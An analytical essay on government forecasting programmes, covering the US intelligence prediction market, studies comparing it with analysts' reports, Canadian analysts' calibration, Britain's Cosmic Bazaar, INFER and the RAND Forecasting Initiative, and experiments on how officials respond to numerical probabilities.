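In 2010, IARPA and an office of the Director of National Intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market to people with access to the agencies' classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimates that about 4,300 participants made about 190,000 forecasts. Several hundred of them traded regularly. Participants traded in points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. The market lasted until its funding ran out in 2020.

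A market with so few regular traders can't rely on finding a seller for every buyer, so this one used a logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a program always quotes a price and changes it after each trade. A trader who moves the price from *p* to *r* gains *b* × ln(*r*/*p*) points if the event happens and *b* × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't, where *b* sets the size of the stakes. With *b* at 100, moving the price from 30% to 40% wins about 29 points if the event happens and loses about 15 if it doesn't. A trader who believes the chance is 40% can expect to gain about 2 points from this move, and would expect less from stopping at any other price. The rule therefore rewards traders for moving the price to the probability they believe, just as a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating it.

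The market gave the agencies a dated probability for each question, and someone would later score it. The agencies had lacked such forecasts before. Analysts' written reports also contained forecasts, but mostly in words.

### Comparing the market with written reports

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) turned statements from 41 intelligence reports into 99 questions for the market, in order to score both. The reports dated from between October 2012 and May 2014, and each gave the consensus of analysts from several agencies. In an invented example that resembles the real ones, analysts have "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence. The matching question is whether two named groups will clash before 1 January 2014, with at least 100 deaths in a week.

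To get a number from the prose, the researchers recruited five experienced analysts who had not written the reports. Each reader worked through four estimates in order:

1. The reader's own probability for the event, before seeing the report.
2. The probability that the report seemed to imply.
3. The probability that the report seemed to imply in the light of events since it came out.
4. The reader's own probability after all this.

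The readers had demanding jobs, so most questions had only two or three readers and 16 had just one. The researchers compared each estimate with the market price on the day the reader submitted it. They published their main results as absolute errors, meaning the gap between the probability and the outcome. Mandel (2019) later published Brier scores from the same data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. They are given here on the ordinary 0-to-1 scale.

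| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Reader's own, before the report | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Implied by the report | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Implied by the report, with current events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Reader's own, after the report | not given | 0.150 |

The market was more accurate than the reports on both measures, and news that broke after the reports came out probably explains at most a small part of its lead. Traders could use that news, and each report's questions were posted 13 to 237 days after it was published. If the news explained the lead, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for delays of up to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50. Letting readers take account of current events closed only about a fifth of the gap. Traders could still have known more between them than any one reader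 did.

Neither set of forecasts was well calibrated. The next table sorts the 99 questions twice, once by the probability the reports implied and once by the market price.

| Probability | Reports: questions | Reports: events that happened | Market: questions | Market: events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 4 | 33 | 1 |
| 20–40% | 29 | 1 | 35 | 4 |
| 40–60% | 22 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
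| 60–80% | 24 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| 80–100% | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

When the market price was around 70%, the event happened about a quarter of the time. The reports did even worse. Events that seemed to be rated at around 50% happened less often than those that seemed to be rated at around 10%. Stastny and Lehner had no firm explanation but suspected the questions were unusually hard.

The counts in the table also imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering 0% every time would have given a mean absolute error of about 0.18, far better than the market's 0.302. That comparison is a little unfair because absolute error favours extreme answers. But answering 18% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.15, also better than the market's 0.188. Nobody could have known the right constant in advance, and the researchers mostly used prices from early in each question's life, when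 forecasting is hardest. Even so, the benchmark the market beat was weak, and both greatly overestimated how many of the events would happen.

### What readers took from the prose

On 83 of the questions, at least two readers estimated the probability that the same report implied. Their highest and lowest estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart on 22 of those questions. Two officials could have read the same report carefully, and one could have thought an event unlikely while the other thought it probable. Scoring such a report for accuracy makes little sense, because it contained no definite forecast.

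When readers in the study changed their own forecasts, they moved towards what the report implied in 153 cases and away from it in 37. Moving towards the report improved accuracy in 72 cases and reduced it in 81, which is no better than chance. Moving away improved accuracy in 32 of the 37 cases. One reader, who started at 60%, judged that the report implied 75% and then went down to 25%.

These readers seem to have learned from the facts and reasoning in the reports while rejecting the conclusions. The evidence is only suggestive, because the 37 cases are a small subset that nobody picked out in advance and the readers also knew about recent events. But this interpretation fits the fall in their average Brier score from 0.194 to 0.150. If this interpretation is right, an AI policy adviser who forecasts poorly could still help a well-informed official forecast better.

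### Mandel's objection and the reply

David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, argued that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts who weren't trading in it, rather than with the reports they read. The analysts wrote down their own forecasts immediately before judging what each report implied, and Mandel thought it implausible that they could put those forecasts out of their minds. Their own probabilities and the ones they inferred from the reports had a correlation of 0.52. Across the five analysts, the accuracy of the two had a correlation of 0.98, so an analyst who forecast badly also made the reports look inaccurate. The best analyst's average Brier score was 0.145 and the worst's was 0.362.

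Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188, although each reader worked alone. The market looks clearly better on absolute error, but the Brier score is the fairer test because it does not reward exaggeration. The readers' accuracy weakens the idea that the market beat the reports because it pooled many people's knowledge. Mandel points to other differences that could have mattered. Traders chose their questions and got regular feedback, while the analysts who wrote reports mostly did not choose their subjects and were under much more pressure to justify themselves.

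In a published reply, the two researchers pointed out that a reader's own forecasts should correlate with the report's even if the reader is perfectly fair, because both concern the same events. They gave the example of someone who forecasts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then accurately copies down a weather website's forecasts. The two lists will match closely because summers are hotter than winters. A better test is to compare one reader's own forecasts with a different reader's interpretation of the report, since one person's opinions can't bias another's reading. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when the forecasts and interpretation came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations suggests that about 12% of the variation in interpretations came from readers' own views.

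They also said the study measured how accurate the reports were as readers understood them. They rejected the idea that each report contained a true probability for readers to recover, because an author who writes "fair chance" may have no number in mind.

The reply largely answers the point about the 0.52 correlation. The 0.98 is not strong evidence because it comes from only five people. Some bias remains, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap between the market and the reports. The reply is less convincing about why the market did better. The researchers suggested that combining independent forecasts works better than negotiating a consensus, but individual readers matched the market without combining forecasts.

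Still, on these questions, an official would have got more accurate probabilities from the market than by inferring them from the reports. The study does not show that the traders were better forecasters than the people who wrote the reports, who might have done as well if asked for numbers. Mandel proposed a cleaner test, in which market traders and analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions. Some analysts would use the agencies' approved terms for probability, which have fixed numerical ranges, and others would give numerical probabilities.

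### Where the 30% claim comes from

A much more famous claim, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, goes back to a Washington Post column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. Citing someone involved in the project, he wrote that its top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepts and other secret data. He did not publish the figures behind this comparison.

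People have usually supported the claim with a later, unpublished comparison by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues. It covered 139 questions that ran on both the Good Judgment Project and the classified market from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method scored 0.15 and the market 0.23 (lower is better), an improvement of 34.7%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that Ignatius can't have seen this comparison, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have had results from an earlier year.

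Goldstein's comparison doesn't test superforecasters either. The winning method, "All Surveys Logit", combined forecasts from ordinary participants and superforecasters, weighted them by each person's past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and then extremized the combined forecast. The analysts traded in a market. The two sides therefore differed both in who was forecasting and in how their forecasts were combined. Separating the effects of these differences would require all four combinations below.

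| | Prediction market | Weighted and extremized poll |
|---|---|---|
| Project volunteers | About as accurate as the analysts' market | 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market |
| Analysts with classified access | The baseline | Not tested |

The top row suggests that the volunteers' lead came mostly from the method, because it largely disappeared when they also traded in a market. Polling the analysts might have closed much of the gap, as some have argued, but nobody did so. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, which usually makes a winner look better than it is. That probably matters little here, because several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

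Good Judgment has tried to support the original claim with evidence from the following year, when superforecasters did have their own market. The company found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and All Surveys Logit, which makes it plausible that a superforecasters' market would also have beaten the analysts' market. But this evidence comes from a different year's questions, and failing to find a difference does not show that the two methods are equally good.

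Careful people repeated the stronger version for years. A 2017 paper by Mellers and other members of the project stated that superforecasters had outperformed intelligence analysts by roughly 30%, and cited Goldstein. Technicalities and colleagues first wrote that Goldstein had tested superforecasters, then changed their review after a reader objected. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that imprecise wording on Good Judgment's website added to the confusion. All of them knew a great deal about forecasting, but the claim was hard to check because it began with a leak and rested on an unpublished paper.

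Volunteers using public information did about as well in a market as analysts who could read secret reports, so access to those reports gave the analysts no obvious advantage on these questions. But some of the analysts may have been trading for fun on subjects far from their own, while the project paid its volunteers. Inside information could also matter more in AI, where an employee who has seen an unreleased model's test results has a large advantage in predicting the next benchmark score.

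Goldstein did not compare anyone with ordinary analysis either. The classified market was itself an experiment, and its prices were not the forecasts that the agencies normally gave officials.

### Canadian analysts who wrote down numbers

The best evidence about ordinary analysis comes from the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Alan Barnes, who ran the division, had his analysts attach a number to each verbal forecast, so that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made between March 2005 and December 2011. Barnes was assessing his own division, but two experts from outside it determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 cases they both judged.

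The analysts did very well, with 94% of the forecasts on the right side of 50%. The mean Brier score was 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale, and it is possible to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score someone would get by always forecasting the overall frequency of events. Resolution lowers that score, and miscalibration raises it. For the Canadian forecasts, the score was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. The analysts' error was about 69% lower than that of a constant forecast. In the American study, both the market and the reports scored worse than a constant forecast of that study's overall frequency would have.

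The typical gap between the Canadians' stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 13 percentage points, compared with about 22 for the American market and 31 for the reports. The Canadians also erred in the opposite direction, towards caution. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious about difficult forecasts and those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes think this is because analysts have to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability makes people more self-critical under similar conditions, but the Canadian study had no unaccountable analysts for comparison.

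Because the errors were so regular, the researchers could correct most of them afterwards. They extremized the forecasts, using the formula above with *a* set to 2.2, and the typical gap fell from 13 points to about 4. A simpler version, which changed 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, worked almost as well. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably do less well on new ones. They warned other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records. The correction would also be dangerous for advice about catastrophes. The simpler version turned every 10% into 0%, which improves the average score but could lead officials to ignore the risks they may most need to prepare for.

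The scores were good partly because they covered only forecasts that could be scored. The researchers left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. Analysts also gave no number to 16% of their unconditional forecasts, because words such as "could" and "might" were too imprecise. The AI Security Institute's warning to Burnham would have been one of these vague forecasts. Counting them as 50% raised the Brier score, where lower is better, to 0.097, which is still a good result.

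Tetlock and Mellers (2014) objected in a commentary, *Judging political judgment*, that the questions may have been easy. More than half of the forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts were nearly certain and right. Experts had rated the questions' difficulty only after the outcomes were known, when many surprises look obvious. Nearly all the forecasts also concerned events less than a year away, while the experts in Tetlock's earlier book often forecast five or more years ahead. Tetlock and Mellers noted that the best teams in the IARPA tournament had reached similar Brier scores over similar periods. The Canadian score of 0.074 equals about 0.15 on the tournament's scale, which is between superforecasters' scores in the middle of the period a question was open and their scores at the end.

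Mandel and Barnes took up this objection in a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They collected 3,622 Canadian forecasts and could score 2,013 of them by converting verbal terms into numbers. Calibration was again very good, with the same excess of caution, and they found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason. The forecasts that analysts highlighted as major conclusions were as accurate as the rest. But nobody has given the same questions to Canadian analysts and to a tournament or market, so it is unknown which would be more accurate.

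The Canadian unit is unusual, because most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, and so don't know how accurate they are or which way they tend to err (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*). But Barnes's additions to ordinary analysis took little extra work. His analysts kept writing the same kind of reports, without a tournament, a market or regular feedback on their scores. The officials who received those reports saw only the words, not the numbers. Mandel explained in Policy Options that the analysts kept the numbers in internal versions, partly to remind themselves what their words were supposed to mean.

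## Did governments use the forecasts they paid for?

The American agencies' classified market ran for ten years, but its prices, like the Canadian analysts' numbers, seldom reached officials. Governments and their sponsors have found it much harder to get forecasts into the documents officials read than to set up forecasting platforms and recruit thousands of people to them. There is almost no public evidence of a forecast changing a decision.

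### The Policy Analysis Market

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned the first of these markets. Its Policy Analysis Market would have let people trade contracts on political events, mostly in the Middle East. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) traces the project to the need for agencies to share information better after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In principle, a price could combine what people in several agencies knew without anyone sharing documents.

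In July 2003, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the market as a scheme for betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading began. The senators objected to people profiting from violence, and there was little discussion of whether the market's prices would have been accurate. The later classified market avoided this objection by using points instead of money.

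### A market that no office wanted to run

IARPA's job is to develop new methods, not to run finished systems, so once the classified market was working, it needed a "transition partner", an office that would take it over and get its forecasts into intelligence reports. Samotin and colleagues report that the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took on this role and then handed the market back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running it was outside their remit, and the funding ran out in 2020.

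New technology often fails between the prototype a research agency will pay for and the mature product that other offices want, a gap US defence officials call "the valley of death". Ciocca and colleagues think forecasting is especially likely to fail at this stage, because officials can't see it working as they can with a new aircraft. Some programmes also began without a clear intended user.

The same report lists 13 American forecasting programmes that began between 1994 and 2018. By 2022, only the CIA's Political Instability Task Force, which mostly uses statistical models, was still running. Many of the others were research projects that were always going to end, so their closure is not in itself a failure. But the classified market did not become the permanent service it was meant to be.

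One of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated from memory that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market over its life. That is at best one citation for every 9,500 forecasts. The estimate leaves out any analysts who checked a price and revised a draft without saying so. The same interviewee thought the market would have appeared in more reports if its forecasts had been easier to cite under the agencies' rules for documenting sources. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use the tournament's prediction polls in a finished report, although analysts received the Good Judgment Project's training course.

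### Why insiders think it failed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals for half an hour each between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to an ambassador and a national security adviser, and their median time in government was 12 years. The researchers started with five possible explanations for why the agencies neglected crowd forecasts and sorted the answers under them. One person's answer could count towards several.

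| Explanation | Share of interviewees | People | What they described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | 15 | No office was responsible for the forecasts, and analysts gained nothing by using them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | 14 | Officials did not see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | 12 | Analysts and officials did not know how well the forecasts had done |
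| Difficulty of use | 8% | 2 | Busy analysts had no time for a new platform |
| Unclear methods | 8% | 2 | People distrusted numbers that came without an explanation |

These percentages come mainly from answers to a question about how to make future forecasting programmes permanent, and the researchers inferred from that advice what had gone wrong before. They counted an answer towards an explanation if any one researcher thought it was related. The gap between 60% and 48% is only three people and could easily be chance, but the top three explanations are too far ahead of the bottom two for chance to easily explain the difference.

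The researchers also mostly approached people they knew through forecasting projects or their own research, some of whom suggested colleagues. Everyone they interviewed already knew about the market or the tournament, so the interviewees probably liked crowd forecasting more than most intelligence staff do. The sample left out analysts who had never heard of the market, and they may be a large part of the reason so few reports cited it. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees' perceptions of the causes may be wrong.

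Several interviewees thought analysts had reasons to avoid the forecasts. One interviewee could understand why mid-level officials would be apprehensive, because the numbers "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another said that analysts fear being second-guessed and usually try other sources only after a disaster on the scale of 9/11. A third said that the market threatened the hierarchy by giving a junior analyst's view the same value as a senior analyst's.

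These were mostly guesses about other people's motives, but the incentive is easy to see. An analyst who writes that a coup is likely and also cites a market price of 30% lets every reader check the analyst's judgement. If the coup doesn't happen, the analyst looks worse than the market, and there is no penalty for leaving the price out. An AI policy adviser who disagrees with a public forecast has the same reason not to mention it.

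Ignorance explains only part of the doubt about the market's accuracy. One interviewee, a former analyst, had assumed that the traders were bored staff without a real job to do. But Stastny and Lehner did not publish their comparison of the market with written reports until 2018, two years before the funding ran out, and even that study left room for doubt.

### Should analysts have to cite the crowd?

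Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them. Sixty per cent said yes. One argued the requirement would stop people from politicising or cherry-picking the analysis as it moved up the chain of command. Another thought analysts would never invest in the platform unless they had to use it.

Opponents expected compulsion to backfire. One said it would encourage analysts to comply without coming to see the forecasts as useful. Another said people would not take a compulsory exercise seriously, and a third warned that analysts' resentment could eventually undermine the platform.

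Ciocca and colleagues, who seem to draw on the same 25 interviews, report that nearly all the interviewees wanted analysts to explain any disagreement with a crowd forecast. This is much wider agreement than in the other account, but on a narrower rule. Officials worried that requiring everyone to include the forecasts would make analysis too rigid. The two accounts are compatible because the interviewers asked about a duty to cite forecasts and a duty to explain disagreement in a single question.

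The narrower rule is a form of process accountability, since it requires reasons without punishing a wrong answer. It would also apply when the analyst and the crowd disagree, which is when the official has most to learn. But analysts could avoid it by writing too vaguely to contradict any forecast.

### Accurate but not useful

Some officials had a more basic doubt about whether the forecasts were useful. One told Samotin and colleagues that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another thought that forecasting enthusiasts asked about things they could measure, which made intelligence analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". A third found the forecasts interesting but said officials would mean to read them and rarely do so.

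This objection is often right. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £200 million. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%, so an official should take it whether the chance is 20% or 40%, and a forecast that distinguished between the two would not change the decision. A forecast that distinguished between 2% and 8% would. If the precaution cost £60 million, the threshold would be 30%, and the official would need to know whether the chance was 20% or 40%. A forecast is therefore useful only if someone has worked out which decision it affects and where the threshold lies, which a market price does not show.

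The choice of questions also gave senior officials little reason to look at the forecasts. According to *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, the organisers of IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of relevance to policy. That made sense for research, because comparing forecasting methods takes many questions that resolve quickly, and it doesn't matter much what they are about.

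Most interviewees who complained about officials' lack of interest thought one powerful supporter could solve the problem. If an under-secretary asked for the crowd's forecast in every briefing, or if forecasts appeared in the President's Daily Brief, analysts would have a reason to supply them. Samotin and colleagues agree that officials' lack of interest is the most fundamental obstacle. One interviewee thought a few stories about forecasts that had influenced senior officials would do more good than any rigorous study of accuracy. That may be right about bureaucracies, but a platform promoted this way could spread even if its forecasts were inaccurate.

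### Cosmic Bazaar

Britain opened its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. It is a prediction poll for people in government, who use public information and can see how they rank for accuracy. In its first year, 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). They answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date. Between 30 and 40 questions were open at a time, and about 200 people forecast regularly each month.

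Cosmic Bazaar kept growing. Ciocca and colleagues report a total of 19,000 forecasts by November 2021, and INFER (2023), an American forecasting platform that worked with it, reports 2,000 forecasters by February 2023. Cosmic Bazaar belonged to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office is responsible for the standard of intelligence analysis across the British government, but no comparable office ever took ownership of the American market.

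Ciocca and colleagues suggest Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States and praise how widely people took part in it. But they give no figures for the accuracy of its forecasts or for how often intelligence reports cited them, so the comparison with the American market is incomplete. That market also attracted thousands of participants, but its forecasts went almost unused.

Forecasters on Cosmic Bazaar could vote for each other's comments and attend seminars on the questions, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. They are anonymous, which may have made officials less afraid of leaving a record of their mistakes, but it also means a minister can't use their scores to decide which adviser to believe.

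In 2023, Cosmic Bazaar and INFER agreed to ask their crowds the same questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. This could have shown whether British officials and outside volunteers made different forecasts about AI, and which group was more accurate. INFER closed the topic on 1 January 2024, and neither programme seems to have published the comparison. The closure is also the last dated public trace of Cosmic Bazaar. Its current status is unknown, and it may still be running, since an intelligence body has no need to publicise its tools.

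### The National Intelligence Council's pilot

In September 2021, Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new crowd forecasting platform in 2022. The council had handed back the earlier market. According to Ciocca and colleagues, the wider project, INFER, was to have three platforms, one open to the public and two for civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

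The public platform opened in February 2022, but there is no public sign that the government platforms did. Two years later, INFER's successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), still described classified government sites as a goal. The Federation of American Scientists' memo, addressed to the administration that took office in 2025, urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting. It attributed the failure of earlier attempts largely to internal politics. The pilot probably never became a regular service, although a classified platform could exist without outsiders knowing.

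Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees, who knew a lot about forecasting, how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within the next five to ten years. The average answer was 74%. Five years have passed since the first interviews, and the longer deadline runs until about 2032. But the forecast will be hard to score because nobody defined "adopt". It is unclear whether a short pilot would count, or a public platform that officials sometimes consulted.

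### Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

Only the public platform had questions about AI. It began in 2020 as Foretell, run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Russell (2022) announced the platform's move to INFER in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*. The University of Maryland ran INFER with a software company, Cultivate Labs. INFER's questions included which countries would take the lead in AI research, chips and software, and in keeping skilled people.

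The money to start INFER came from a foundation, not the US government. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $7,993,780 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*. Open Philanthropy also funded the report by Ciocca and colleagues, which recommended that the government adopt such platforms. That does not discredit the report, but its optimism about INFER did not come from an independent source. INFER's founders believed that every major US policy decision should draw on the collective intelligence of government staff and outside supporters, according to INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022).

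RAND took over the platform in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. People made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, according to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). In one project, RAND researchers asked the platform's forecasters about China's ability to build lithography machines, which are essential for making advanced AI chips, and compared the answers with forecasts from RAND's own analysts. An unnamed part of the US government asked for forecasts on security risks and on China's AI technology.

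RAND described most of the benefits as still to come. It said the lithography forecasts "will help inform proposed policy actions", and researchers working on Africa planned to use theirs in later commentaries. RAND did not name any decision that a forecast had changed, even in a review meant to show the programme's impact. Some effects may have been confidential, and a year is a short time for research to reach policy, but outsiders cannot tell whether any official acted differently because of the platform.

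The platform did more to identify good forecasters. A group of 50 "Pro Forecasters" consistently beat the rest of the crowd in 2024, and RAND hired six of them to coach its analysts. One member of the group was Lennart Heim, who also studied the computing power behind advanced AI at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. He was a rare AI policy adviser whose forecasts someone else had scored, so an official who consulted him could have asked about his record. Other advisers may have taken part, but the leaderboards list forecasters under usernames they chose.

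The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed its platform and left a read-only archive. In May 2025, RAND (2025) wanted the initiative to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions, and at the start of February 2026 it was still opening questions that would run until the end of July. By the initiative's own count, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions over seven seasons. It has scored 298 of those questions.

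The closing notice is undated and gives no reason. RAND must have closed the platform after early April 2026, because the archive includes the result of a question that depended on Arctic sea ice data for March. Coefficient Giving had closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March. The timing suggests that money may have been a problem, but there is no public evidence that the platform still depended on that fund, and Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through its other programmes.

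Forecasters on the platform wrote 183,752 explanations, or about nine for every ten forecasts. This gave officials the reasons they had complained were missing from the classified market. But no minister could read 450 explanations per question, so someone had to summarise them and connect them to a decision. The classified market had also lacked an office to do this.

### Forecasts inside ordinary analysis

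RAND published a different approach in the same year that it closed the platform. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) argues that agencies should build forecasting into the methods their analysts already use, rather than replace those methods. These include scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which analysts take an opponent's side.

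For example, an analyst might write three scenarios for China's AI industry over the next five years. In one, Chinese companies no longer need foreign chipmaking machines. An early sign of this would be a Chinese company selling an advanced lithography machine by the end of 2028, which is specific enough to forecast and score. The official would read the scenarios as usual, but could also see the probability of each early sign and how it had changed since the last report.

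The interviews offer some support for this idea. One interviewee said that officials struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them, and others wanted forecasts to appear alongside the rest of the intelligence. Putting a numerical forecast in the same paragraph as a word like "likely" would also show readers more precisely what the analyst meant, since "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 80% under the agencies' 2015 standards.

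Analysts would probably resist this less than they resisted a rival platform, partly because they would still choose the scenarios and decide which signs to forecast. Only their forecasts of the signs would get a score, so an analyst could forecast every sign well and still be wrong about what the signs meant for policy.

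## Do officials change their minds when shown a probability or a track record?

Officials can see a forecast without being influenced by it. Before US forces raided Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama, who ordered the raid, later called it "a 55-45 situation". This case doesn't show whether the numbers affected his decision, because we don't know what he would have done if he had heard the same intelligence in words. Experiments can make that comparison, and several have tested officials instead of students.

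### Percentages instead of words

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested 407 national security officials at two US military colleges. Most were American officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and a quarter were civilians. The officials read fictional proposals, such as a raid to free three hostages held by Islamic State in Syria. The proposals included probabilities, and the researchers randomly assigned officials to read these either as words or as percentages. The officials then rated their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

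Officials who read the hostage story were less supportive of the raid and more supportive of waiting when the probabilities were given as percentages instead of words. Critics had feared that numerical probabilities would make shaky judgements look scientific and encourage officials to rush. Among 199 officials who read only that story, average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with percentages, while support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The same version of the story produced a similar drop in support for the raid in the main group of 208. But that group also read about a drone strike and about aid to local security forces, and across all three proposals the percentages made almost no difference to support. Officials who saw percentages were slightly more confident in their decisions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

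The drop in support for the raid may be due more to how the researchers converted words into numbers than to the use of numbers itself. They assigned each word the midpoint of its range on a seven-step scale that US intelligence agencies had used. According to an earlier review that Friedman and colleagues cite, people usually understand some of these words differently.

| Event in the hostage story | In words | As a percentage | How people usually read the word |
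|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, the raid frees them alive | very likely | 80% | 85% |
| US soldiers are hurt or killed | even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians are hurt or killed | unlikely | 35% | 16% |

The percentages describe a worse plan than the words do, as people usually read them. They imply a 52% chance of a successful rescue (0.65 × 0.80), compared with about 59% for the words, and more than twice the risk to civilians. Officials who saw words also saw the whole scale in order, which may have narrowed the gap. But if this explanation is right, the experiment shows that officials can approve a risky plan because they think "unlikely" means something much safer than the analyst intended. It doesn't show that numbers make people cautious.

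Better wording for probabilities would help a little. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales of probability terms from evidence about how people use them. Readers understood these scales better than those used by the US National Intelligence Council, Britain's Defence Intelligence and the UN's climate panel.

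Percentages did some harm when officials made estimates of their own. The main group answered 35 questions, mostly factual ones such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from the seven words, because they made more extreme estimates. Other ways of converting the words into numbers reduce the gap to between 6% and 8%, and among the more accurate half of the officials it was small enough to be chance. The Canadian analysts who wrote down numbers erred towards caution instead, but they used numbers for years as part of their job, and managers checked their work.

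Training may correct much of this overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. Training this short could be given to every minister's private office, although better test scores do not guarantee better decisions.

### Good news and uncertain evidence

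The hostage experiment compared two ways of presenting a probability, but it didn't measure updating, because nobody recorded what the officials thought beforehand. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) did measure it, in 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly from government agencies and ministries. The rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations.

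Participants considered a programme to increase school enrolment and spread probabilities over its possible effects. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies and did the same again. The researchers could therefore calculate how much weight each person gave the new evidence, using a simple formula:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Someone who expects a gain of 2 percentage points, sees a study result of 4 and moves to 3 has a *k* of 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, *k* should depend on how uncertain the person's expectation and the study's result are. It should be 0.5 if they are equally uncertain, and 0.2 if the study's margin of error is twice as wide as the person's.

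Participants gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. The difference in *k* was about 0.17 in one analysis, but only 0.08, which could be chance, when Vivalt and Coville excluded people with a *k* below 0 or above 1. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though this finding was less consistent. The researchers estimate that after six studies, a typical participant would put a programme's effect about 9% higher than someone with the same starting views who followed Bayes' rule. The participant's range of plausible effects would also be 31% too narrow.

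Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. The experiment found no clear difference in how the two groups updated, but it included so few policymakers that it could have missed a modest difference.

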